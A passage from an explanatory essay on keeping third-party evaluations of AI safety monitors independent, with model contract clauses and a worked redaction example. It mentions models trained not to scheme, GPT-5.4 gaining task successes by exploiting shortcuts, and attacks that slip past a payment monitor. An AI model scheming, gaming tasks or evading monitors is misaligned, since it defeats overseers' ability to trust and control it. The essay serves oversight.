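None of these studies measured how often companies used their powers. Kasenda and colleagues did not see the separate contracts and did not ask the doctors whether anyone had interfered. The protocols are old, but the Danish trials, approved about a decade later, give little sign of improvement, since 29 of the 32 fully industry-sponsored ones still had explicit limits on publication. Paludan-Müller and colleagues could not publish detailed examples because they had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the documents.

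### How results change before readers see them

Antidepressant trials offer a rare chance to compare what happened in a study with what readers were told. Companies seeking approval for a drug in the United States must report all their mid- and late-stage trials to the FDA, which reviews the results itself. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared those reviews with the journal articles for 74 trials of 12 drugs, involving 12,564 patients.

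| FDA's view of the trial | Published in line with that view | Published as if positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | – | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 3 | 11 | 22 | 36 |

A doctor who read the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) looked positive. The FDA had judged only 51% of the 74 trials positive. The drugs' average effect also appeared 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data, and for individual drugs the exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69%.

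The 22 unpublished trials resemble silent exits, but the 11 published in a positive light are more relevant to co-authorship because their results were published and readers were still left with the wrong impression. An article can mislead in this way by opening its results section with a favourable comparison instead of the one the trial was designed to make. Tarnwick would mislead readers in the same way if it persuaded Oldmere to open the report with the monitor's 94% on Tarnwick's own test set.

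Turner and colleagues studied only one class of drugs and could not tell whether companies and authors had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. In an update, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) found a weaker version of the same pattern among 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones, up from about one negative trial in ten for the older drugs. In two trials of desvenlafaxine, journal articles reported as significant results that were not statistically significant in the FDA's review.

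The improvement followed new requirements to register trials and report their results, although the study cannot show that the requirements caused it. AI safety products also have no equivalent of the FDA's files, so if Oldmere and Tarnwick publish a slanted report together, no regulator will have a second set of results for a researcher to find later.

Cochrane's 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions were only 0.83 times as likely to agree with their own results. If conclusions matched results in 80 of every 100 studies with other funding, they would match in about 66 of every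 100 industry-sponsored ones.

Industry-sponsored studies did about as well as other studies on most standard measures of quality, and better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment, so poor methods do not explain the difference. A buyer who carefully checked how Oldmere tested the monitor could therefore miss a problem in how the report interprets the tests.

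Cochrane rated the evidence on favourable results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. The review measured sponsorship, not authorship or veto rights. Sponsored trials may have more favourable results because companies pay for trials of the products most likely to succeed, or choose a weak treatment for comparison. The mismatch between results and conclusions is harder to explain this way, but the evidence for it comes from only six papers.

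### The medical editors' rules

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) writes the rules on authorship that many medical journals follow. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four conditions, all of which an author must meet:

- a substantial contribution to the study's design, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting its data
- drafting the article or reviewing it critically for important content
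- final approval of the version to be published
- responsibility for making sure that someone investigates and resolves questions about the accuracy of any part of the work.

Under these conditions, a Tarnwick engineer who only installed the monitor would deserve thanks in the report but not authorship. Final approval is more awkward for an evaluator, because it keeps people's names off claims they reject but can also become a veto.

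Even before its latest revision, ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* told authors to avoid sponsor agreements that interfere with their access to all the data or their ability to analyse and publish it independently. Journals may ask to see such agreements in confidence.

In January, ICMJE (2026) updated its guidance on sponsor agreements and added a section on data, which recommends that every author be able to review the data behind the results. When academics work with a company, at least one academic should have accessed the primary data and be able to take part in the analysis. Research agreements should explicitly guarantee this access, and editors may ask which authors had it.

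Reporting guidelines recommended disclosing publication agreements, but only 98 of the 388 articles that Kasenda and colleagues found mentioned one. Universities' stated policies seem to have been stricter than common practice. Kasenda and colleagues cite a 2004 survey in which about 85% of 107 American medical schools said they would refuse a contract that let a sponsor revise articles or decide whether to publish them. Academics helped to analyse the data in 79 of 200 trials, which suggests that many collaborations would have failed the new test of data access. It is too early to know whether the 2026 rules will change much.

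For an AI safety product, Oldmere does better to let Tarnwick check the setup and the facts while keeping it out of the analysis. Some evaluators might prefer complete separation. AAEM's *Guidelines for Researchers Involved in Manufacturer-Sponsored Trials*, from a body of emergency doctors, proposes that manufacturers take no part in running a trial or analysing its results and that the study's authors write the whole report, and it rules out sending the manufacturer the report before publication. That would prevent pressure over wording, but it would have made an error like NSS Labs' misconfiguration of CrowdStrike's product even harder to catch.

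The editors' rules have some force because doctors need to publish in journals, and a journal can reject an article. An evaluator usually publishes on its own website, so Oldmere and Tarnwick would have to write similar rules into their contract. A large customer could then refuse to rely on any report that broke them.

### Three forms of authorship in AI evaluations

An AI developer and an outside evaluator can co-author a paper, the developer can summarise the evaluator's findings, or the evaluator can publish its own report. The best-known examples concern frontier models, not commercial safety products.

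In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a joint paper about training models not to scheme, which means secretly pursuing goals of their own. The work is close to a test of a safety measure by its maker and an outside evaluator. A joint byline implies that both organisations accept the text, but readers can't tell from it whose view would have prevailed in a disagreement. The excerpts OpenAI has published from its contracts for outside assessments include no procedure for handling disagreements.

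System cards give the developer the most control. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. Before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel of experts to try biological tasks on versions of the models that did not refuse harmful requests. The experts scored how much the answers would help someone less skilled. OpenAI then reported the exercise in its own system cards, so it controlled the text. A system card lets readers see all of a model's tests in one place, but an expert who thought OpenAI had softened the findings would have needed another way to say so.

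OpenAI handled outside criticism more openly when it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. It asked outside assessors to review how it had estimated the worst harm someone could cause by retraining the model. Over several weeks the assessors made recommendations, some of which led OpenAI to change its method. In its paper and the system card, OpenAI recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected others. Readers could see where the assessors and OpenAI had disagreed, although OpenAI wrote the account of both sides.

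An evaluator can publish separately, as SecureBio did with its report on GPT-5.5. SecureBio says it keeps control of the analysis, interpretation and writing in its public reports, apart from the limited redactions its policy allows. It publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It also publishes corrections if it finds an error or changes its mind.

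Publishing a separate report does not always give an evaluator full control over it. OpenAI's right of approval also covers assessors' own publications, and the company lists METR's GPT-5 report, Apollo Research's report on the o1 model and a GPT-5 assessment by the security firm Irregular among those it reviewed. Each evaluator published under its own name, so readers could not tell from the name alone that OpenAI had reviewed the text.

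| Form | Example | Who controlled the text | What readers may not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint paper | Apollo Research and OpenAI on scheming | Both signed it, but the byline does not show who had the final say | Which side softened or strengthened a conclusion |
| Summary in a system card | Expert tests of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | OpenAI | What the experts would have written themselves |
| Separate report | SecureBio on GPT-5.5 | SecureBio, under its own policy, with redaction of confidential information | What the developer asked it to change |

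Readers often have little information for judging any of these forms. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang et al., 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier AI systems, some by developers and some by outsiders. A report received two points for describing a feature thoroughly, one for describing it minimally and none for leaving it out. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested but 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Only three reports, all from developers, included anything on that subject. The scores measure how thoroughly the reports described each feature, not whether the reports were honest, and the newest report in the sample dates from early 2025.

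OpenAI's playbook recommends fuller reports that cover the claim under test, the system, the budget, the methods and the checks for misleading results. But it does not ask evaluators to disclose who approved the text either.

A separate report is the safest choice for most product tests because readers know whose judgement they are getting. Tarnwick can still publish its own summary, as developers do in system cards, as long as it links to Oldmere's report.

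### Safeguards for a joint report

If Tarnwick still insists on authorship, or its engineers have earned it, Oldmere can try to preserve its independence with a contribution statement, an analysis plan, control of the data and a right to disagree in public.

A contribution statement lists who did what. It takes almost no effort to write, but it is useful only if it is specific. "Both organisations contributed to the analysis" could mean that an engineer corrected a version number or rewrote the conclusions. A better statement would be "Tarnwick's engineers installed the monitor and wrote the description of its detection rules. Oldmere alone designed the tests, scored them and wrote the conclusions." It should also name the person who had the final say.

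Readers cannot always trust such statements, as the 18 misleading articles in the study by Kasenda and colleagues show. Oldmere could therefore publish the clause on authorship and approval itself, since it is unlikely to contain trade secrets. If Tarnwick objects, the confidential reader who checks the redactions could also compare the statement with the contract.

An analysis plan settles how results will be scored before anybody has a reason to argue about it. Suppose the monitor stopped 110 of Oldmere's 500 split payments and raised an alarm about another 140 after the money had gone. Counting the late alarms would raise its score from 22% to 50%. A bank that can reverse payments might reasonably count them, but a bank that cannot would not. The parties can decide this by thinking about customers if they do it before testing, but once the results are in, Tarnwick has an obvious reason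 to prefer the higher score.

Scoring decisions can matter as much in tests of frontier models. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that would take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours when human reviewers disqualified successes that the model had achieved by exploiting shortcuts. The amount of effort also matters. In a hacking test by Britain's AI Security Institute, raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its performance by up to 59%. Oldmere's plan should therefore specify how long the attackers may try, which tools they may use, and how to count a success.

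The plan should name the main result that will open the summary, which would prevent the kind of switch that Turner and colleagues found. Oldmere will sometimes discover something the plan did not cover, like the monitor's failure to detect refunds, and should be free to add it if it is labeled as unplanned.

A published plan does not guarantee a balanced report. In the sample that Siena and colleagues studied, analysis plans were available for 86% of the 303 trials with only industry funding, against 62% of the others. Yet 92% of the industry-only trials reached conclusions that favoured the sponsor. That figure is hard to interpret because the sample contained only highly cited trials, and doctors may be more likely to cite trials of treatments that work. But only one of the 303 trials had made its data available. For the rest, readers could at most check the report against the plan, because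 they couldn't repeat the analysis without the data.

Custody of the data matters for the same reason. If the monitor runs on Tarnwick's servers, Tarnwick may hold the only complete record of its alarms. Oldmere should record every test payment and alarm on its own systems as they happen, so that it can still analyse the results if the relationship breaks down. Oldmere also needs clear ownership of its results. One of OpenAI's contract excerpts provides that an assessor either keeps the right to use its results for research or receives that right back from OpenAI under a licence. In the second case, the evaluator can use its own findings only as the client's licence allows.

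Tarnwick still needs to see enough data to point out errors. Oldmere could show Tarnwick each failed case and explain the score, while keeping a separate set of tests private for later versions. SecureBio similarly keeps some tasks entirely private and compares models' scores on them with their scores on the rest.

Dong's experience with Synthroid shows that holding the data is not enough if the client can forbid publication. The most important safeguard is therefore Oldmere's right to publish alone. As with a late exit, Tarnwick's engineers could remove their names but could not stop the report. Oldmere would then publish on the planned date with a note that the engineers helped with the evaluation but do not endorse its conclusions. The contract should also let Oldmere keep using any passages the engineers drafted. Otherwise, Tarnwick could delay the report by claiming copyright in a description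 of its own product.

If the engineers accept every number but think that Oldmere's attacks were unrealistic, they do not have to leave. They could sign the report and add a short dissent under their own names. Oldmere would need the same right if the contract gave Tarnwick any control over the conclusions, but it would be in a much weaker position, because readers tend to remember the main text. A dissent should rely only on data that both sides have seen. Otherwise Tarnwick could answer a bad score with an impressive internal result that Oldmere had no chance to check.

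A right to publish alone also helps Oldmere during drafting. If both sides know that the report will appear even if Tarnwick doesn't sign it, Tarnwick gains little by refusing to approve a sentence. Oldmere may still give way to protect the relationship, so the confidential reader should see Tarnwick's comments as well as the original draft.

Where possible, Oldmere and Tarnwick should divide the work between two publications. Oldmere would publish the test results and conclusions alone and thank the engineers by name. They could later write a joint paper on why the monitor missed split payments and how Tarnwick repaired it. The engineers would get credit for the part they know best, but could no longer change the 22% because it would already be published. If the joint paper includes a score for the repaired monitor, Oldmere should run that test under the same terms as the first.

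## A full set of contract terms, applied to one evaluation

Suppose Tarnwick repairs its monitor and advertises the new version, 5.0, as catching 95% of harmful actions. It asks Oldmere to test that claim. The two need a contract, but they will find few to copy because such contracts are rarely public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends standard terms of engagement for audits of frontier developers, partly to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. Charnock and colleagues point out that a template would also save both sides from drafting each agreement from scratch.

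The twelve model clauses below are an illustration, not legal advice. A lawyer would need to define their terms and fit them to local law.

### Terms to settle before testing

> 1. Scope and analysis plan: Oldmere will test version 5.0 on 1,000 cases, 200 in each of the five categories in the attached plan. The plan fixes the settings, the definition of a catch, the main score and the publication date. Oldmere will enter the evaluation in a public register before testing starts and will label any later test as unplanned.
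> 2. Access: Tarnwick will supply the version its customers receive, its detection rules, its alarm logs and the help of one engineer. If it refuses a request, it will give a written reason and propose an alternative. Oldmere may publish what it asked for and did not get.
> 3. Payment: Tarnwick will put the full fee in escrow before testing starts. The escrow agent will pay Oldmere when Oldmere delivers the test records and the report, whatever the result. Tarnwick may not cancel agreed future work because of a finding.
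> 4. Data custody: Oldmere owns and keeps its test cases, results and logs. Tarnwick keeps ownership of its software and rules. Tarnwick may not publish Oldmere's data before the report appears. A party that receives a court order for the other's material will tell the other promptly, if the law allows, and hand over only what the order requires.

Before signing, Tarnwick should see the scoring rules and perhaps ten sample cases from each category, so that it can't later call the test unfair. Oldmere should keep the other cases private until testing ends.

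*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends recording such a plan before testing and explaining any later change. The plan would identify the question, the product version, its intended use and the evidence needed for a conclusion. The paper also recommends limiting each finding to the test conditions. A bank that used version 5.0 with a different agent or alarm threshold could not assume that Oldmere's score still applied.

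The access clause is also based on that paper, which treats a well-supported finding of insufficient evidence as a valid result. If Tarnwick withheld its alarm logs, Oldmere could report that it could not tell whether alarms sounded before the money left, so Tarnwick would gain less by withholding them.

Sometimes a client can't supply the evidence because another company holds it. The paper describes how Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside developer for data about its automated system. The agency failed to give the state's auditor credible, complete and timely data, which hampered later audits. Tarnwick may have built its monitor on another company's AI model, so the plan should list any records Tarnwick would have to request from a supplier.

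### Terms for the draft

> 5. Review period: Tarnwick has 14 days to read the draft, prove factual errors and request redactions. If it does not reply, Oldmere may publish. Tarnwick has three working days to review any passage Oldmere revises.
> 6. Permitted redactions: Tarnwick may ask Oldmere to remove only personal data, customers' confidential data, trade secrets Tarnwick supplied, and working attack methods. Oldmere decides, subject to clause 11. Neither party may remove a score, a case count, the product version or a conclusion. Oldmere may leave a category unnamed for up to 90 days while Tarnwick repairs a flaw, but will publish the category's score.
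> 7. Redaction statement: The report will state who could remove material, what Tarnwick asked Oldmere to remove, what Oldmere removed and whether any conclusion depends on it. Tarnwick has no right to approve this statement. Oldmere will keep the unredacted report for five years. Either party may publish this agreement.
> 8. Authorship and dissent: Oldmere alone writes the abstract and conclusions. It will credit Tarnwick's staff for the parts they write. They may take their names off the report or add a signed reply of up to 500 words, but neither delays publication.

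Under clause 5, Oldmere can still read Tarnwick's other comments, such as an engineer's note that an abstract is unclear, but it has no duty to adopt them.

The last sentence of clause 7 will probably meet resistance, but the AI Evaluator Forum asks for openness about "the broader terms of the evaluation" in its letter on frontier developers. Tarnwick could move its prices and technical details to a private annex.

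### Terms for exits, emergencies and advertising

> 9. Exit: Tarnwick may leave at any time. Oldmere will publish the date, the stage reached and any reason Tarnwick gives. Oldmere may publish every test it has completed and, if Tarnwick has received the draft, the full report. Clauses 4 to 12 continue after exit, and Oldmere receives the fee for work done.
> 10. Urgent safety disclosure: If Oldmere reasonably believes that a flaw puts people or money in immediate danger, it will tell Tarnwick at once and may warn affected customers and the authorities before publishing the report. Nothing in this agreement stops anyone from reporting suspected wrongdoing to an authority.
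> 11. Disputes: The referee named in this agreement will decide any disputed redaction within five working days. Oldmere may publish everything else meanwhile. If the referee is late, Oldmere may publish a disputed score but must hold back a disputed attack method. Tarnwick will not sue Oldmere for publishing in line with this agreement.
> 12. Marketing: Tarnwick may quote Oldmere's results only after publication, and only with the product version, the overall score, the lowest category score and a link to the report. If Tarnwick advertises its own catch rate for the same version, it will print Oldmere's beside it. Tarnwick will stop quoting the results for new sales once it changes the monitor's detection rules or underlying model.

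Clause 12 may be the hardest for vendors to accept. Brundage and colleagues argue that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, so findings should lapse when their main assumptions no longer hold. A vendor that updates its detection rules every Friday would then pay for a test it could advertise for less than a week. One compromise would let Tarnwick keep quoting the score if Oldmere reruns the test on 200 fresh cases, 40 from each category, and finds no clear drop. With 200 cases, the margin of error around a score of 81% is about five percentage points, so a rerun would reveal a large decline but not a small one.

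*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* assigns disputes over access to an arbitrator with binding powers and technical disputes over findings to a panel of other evaluators. This arrangement is too elaborate for one product test, so clause 11 relies on a single referee for redactions and leaves the scoring to the analysis plan.

### What the test finds

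Version 5.0 catches 810 of the 1,000 cases. By category, with 200 cases in each, it catches:

- 190 payments to unapproved accounts
- 186 altered invoices
- 180 attempts to copy customer data
- 174 attempts to switch off logging
- 80 split payments.

The overall catch rate is 81%. If the cases are independent and represent the attacks the plan describes, the usual approximation for a 95% interval is:

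0.81 ± 1.96 × √(0.81 × 0.19 / 1,000) = 0.81 ± 0.024

The interval runs from 78.6% to 83.4%. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap from the advertised 95%, because a monitor that caught 95% of such cases would nearly always catch between 936 and 964 out of 1,000.

The interval covers only chance variation among cases. If Oldmere had written 100 attacks and made ten near-copies of each, and the monitor caught or missed each set together, the test would be equivalent to only about 100 independent cases. The interval would then widen to between 73% and 89%, which still excludes 95%. The catch rate also depends on the mix of attacks. The same monitor would catch about 66% of harmful actions at a bank where half of them were split payments. Oldmere should publish the category scores so that buyers can weight them for their own business.

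Tarnwick's first request is to remove the split payments, its worst category. That takes away 200 cases and 80 catches:

(810 − 80) / (1,000 − 200) = 730 / 800 = 91.25%

The reported rate rises from 81% to about 91%, although nobody has altered a result. The interval for the remaining cases runs from 89.3% to 93.2%, so the redacted report would look just as precise as the full one, but its interval would exclude the true overall rate. A reader who knew that the plan had 1,000 cases could calculate that the overall rate was at least 73%, if the monitor missed all the omitted cases, and at most 93%, if it caught them all, which is still below the advertised rate.

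### The same requests under two contracts

Under the weak contract, Tarnwick may redact any non-public information, veto the text and withdraw without announcing it. Evaluators of frontier developers have accepted each of these rights in at least one agreement. The second contract contains the twelve model clauses.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What readers see under the weak contract | What readers see under the model clauses |
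|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The parties sign | Tarnwick's advertised 95% | The 95%, and a register entry with the version, the five categories and a due date of 30 April |
| 9 April | Tarnwick receives the draft | No change | No change |
| 16 April | Tarnwick asks to remove split payments | No change, but the draft score rises to 91% | No change, and the draft score stays at 81% |
| 22 April | Tarnwick asks to soften the abstract | No change, but the draft loses its warning | No change, and the draft keeps its warning |
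| 23 April | Tarnwick leaves | No change, and Oldmere must keep the test secret | The register entry now reads "withdrawn after draft" |
| 30 April | The report is due | Still only the advertised 95% | The full report, with 81% overall and 40% for split payments |

On 16 April Tarnwick argues that publishing the split-payment category would help thieves. Under the weak contract, Oldmere has to delete the category. Under the model clauses, Oldmere refuses but offers to remove one paragraph that gives the amounts and timing needed to evade the monitor. Tarnwick takes the dispute to the referee, who decides on 21 April that removing the paragraph is enough.

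The draft abstract reads, "Version 5.0 caught 81% of harmful actions, not the advertised 95%, and missed most split payments." On 22 April Tarnwick proposes replacing this with "Version 5.0 reliably detected harmful actions in every category reported." Under the weak contract, that sentence would be defensible because the worst category has been removed, and Oldmere would need Tarnwick's approval to publish anything else. Under the model clauses, the request is neither a factual correction nor a permitted redaction, so Oldmere declines it and offers to print a reply from Tarnwick.

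Tarnwick has a reason to leave even after winning both arguments under the weak contract, because a published 91% would still contradict its advertisement. If it stayed, readers would get the 91% and the softened abstract. Once it leaves, they get nothing. Under the model clauses, leaving on 23 April gains Tarnwick very little, and Oldmere prints this note on the report's first page:

Tarnwick withdrew on 23 April 2027, after reading the draft, and gave no reason. It had asked Oldmere to remove the split-payment category and change the abstract, and Oldmere refused both requests. Oldmere did remove one paragraph of attack instructions at Tarnwick's request. No conclusion depends on that paragraph, but readers cannot repeat the split-payment test without it.

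Under the contract with a register entry, a bank choosing a monitor in late April would know to wait a week for the report. Without the entry, the bank might buy the monitor expecting it to miss 50 of every 1,000 harmful actions, when it would miss about 190 on this mix of attacks.

### What the law adds or overrides

The best-known rules on outside AI evaluation apply to the developers of the most capable models, so Tarnwick and Oldmere have to get most of their protection from the contract.

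| Rule | Whom it covers | Could it reach Tarnwick? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models that sign it | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Only indirectly, through a developer that uses its monitor |
| White House accord | Six named companies, voluntarily | No |
| Whistleblower sections of the Illinois and California AI laws | Frontier developers | No, but general whistleblower laws may |
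| Court orders and subpoenas | Anyone who holds relevant evidence | Yes |
| Connecticut's verification pilot | Companies that volunteer their AI systems | Yes, if it volunteers |
| California's register of AI auditors | Auditors, by 2029 | Possibly through Oldmere |

The EU code is a voluntary way for model providers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The code's safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", broadly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess such a model unless it is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed, or they cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts, according to a summary in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*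 (2025) limits the chapter to providers of these models "and not AI systems", so it does not cover a monitor that Tarnwick has built on someone else's model.

The EU's AI Office is also developing a way to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* proposes that evaluators should be free of the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The office discussed the proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and warns that its views may change. Oldmere could adopt the final criteria voluntarily, which would give buyers a public standard to hold it to.

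Illinois has gone further than the EU code by making audits compulsory. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 2028, large frontier developers (companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations) must hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California's nor New York's law on frontier developers requires such audits.

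Several of the Act's rules resemble the model clauses. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the removed material for five years.

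The Act still gives the client more control than clauses 6 and 7 do. The developer, not the auditor, redacts and publishes the report, and nobody has to tell readers whether a conclusion depends on the missing text. The copy that goes to the state is also redacted. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but may find it hard to challenge a redaction without seeing the redacted text.

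The audit also checks the developer's compliance with the Act, not how well a particular safeguard works. But large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks that covers how they use third parties to test their safeguards. A developer that relied on Tarnwick's monitor might therefore want Oldmere's report as evidence, and could insist on a clean redaction statement before buying.

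*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins. This would help them fix problems early, but the Act would probably not require them to publish the result.

The White House accord is weaker still. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed it in September 2026, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to set minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold a board-level compliance review by 31 January. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports. A company could meet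 the December deadline by signing a contract that gives it a full veto.

Whistleblower law can override a confidentiality clause, but only for certain people and disclosures. Illinois's SB 315 bars frontier developers from using a contract to stop staff who handle serious safety risks from telling the authorities about violations or substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk. It seems aimed at developers' own employees, so an outside evaluator should not rely on it. Employees in Illinois depend on the attorney general to enforce the Act, while California's law lets covered employees sue over retaliation, according to Wilson Sonsini. Neither law covers Tarnwick, which trains no frontier model, and a poor catch rate would rarely amount to a catastrophic risk. But SB 315 leaves Illinois's general Whistleblower Act in place, and laws of that kind may protect a Tarnwick employee who reports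 fraud. The last sentence of clause 10 gives staff on both sides the right to report wrongdoing whether or not such a law covers them.

A court can order any vendor to disclose documents. If thieves used split payments to rob one of Tarnwick's customers, the customer could sue and ask the court for Oldmere's original draft, the redaction requests and the emails about the abstract. A confidentiality clause would not normally override a court order, although a judge might limit who could read the documents. SB 315 exempts auditors' working papers and unredacted audit reports in the state's hands from freedom of information requests, but the exemption does not cover product tests. Tarnwick should therefore expect that a deleted finding may come out later, along with proof that the company knew about it.

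A few newer schemes could apply to safety products. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes a Connecticut pilot in which the state may approve up to five organisations to assess AI systems. A company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases, which makes a hidden redaction more serious because a court could rely on an incomplete report. California will let evaluators apply for official recognition and will require AI auditors to register by 2029, but its recognition scheme does not require anyone to have a product tested.

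The EU's AI Act may also help Tarnwick obtain some of the supplier records Oldmere needs. According to the same paper, the Act requires general-purpose model providers to share certain information with companies that build on their models.

### A checklist for reports without a public contract

A buyer can use these questions to judge a finished report without seeing the contract behind it:

1. Did the evaluator announce the test in advance, and do the categories and case numbers in the report match the announcement? If cases are missing, recalculate the score as if the product had failed all of them.
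2. Does a statement explain what the client could remove, what it did remove and whether the conclusions depend on it? A statement that nothing was removed is incomplete if the client also had to approve the text.
3. Who had the final say over the abstract and conclusions, and did any of the client's staff help write them?
4. Does the abstract mention the worst important result in the tables?
5. Who paid, did payment depend on the result, and does the evaluator hope for more work from the client?
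6. Did the evaluator test the version now on sale, at the settings the buyer will use?
7. What did the evaluator ask for and not receive?
8. Could the client have left without readers finding out? If so, treat the evaluator's other published results as a possibly flattering selection.

If the report leaves any of these unanswered, ask the evaluator, and then ask the vendor for permission to see the contract's publication clauses.
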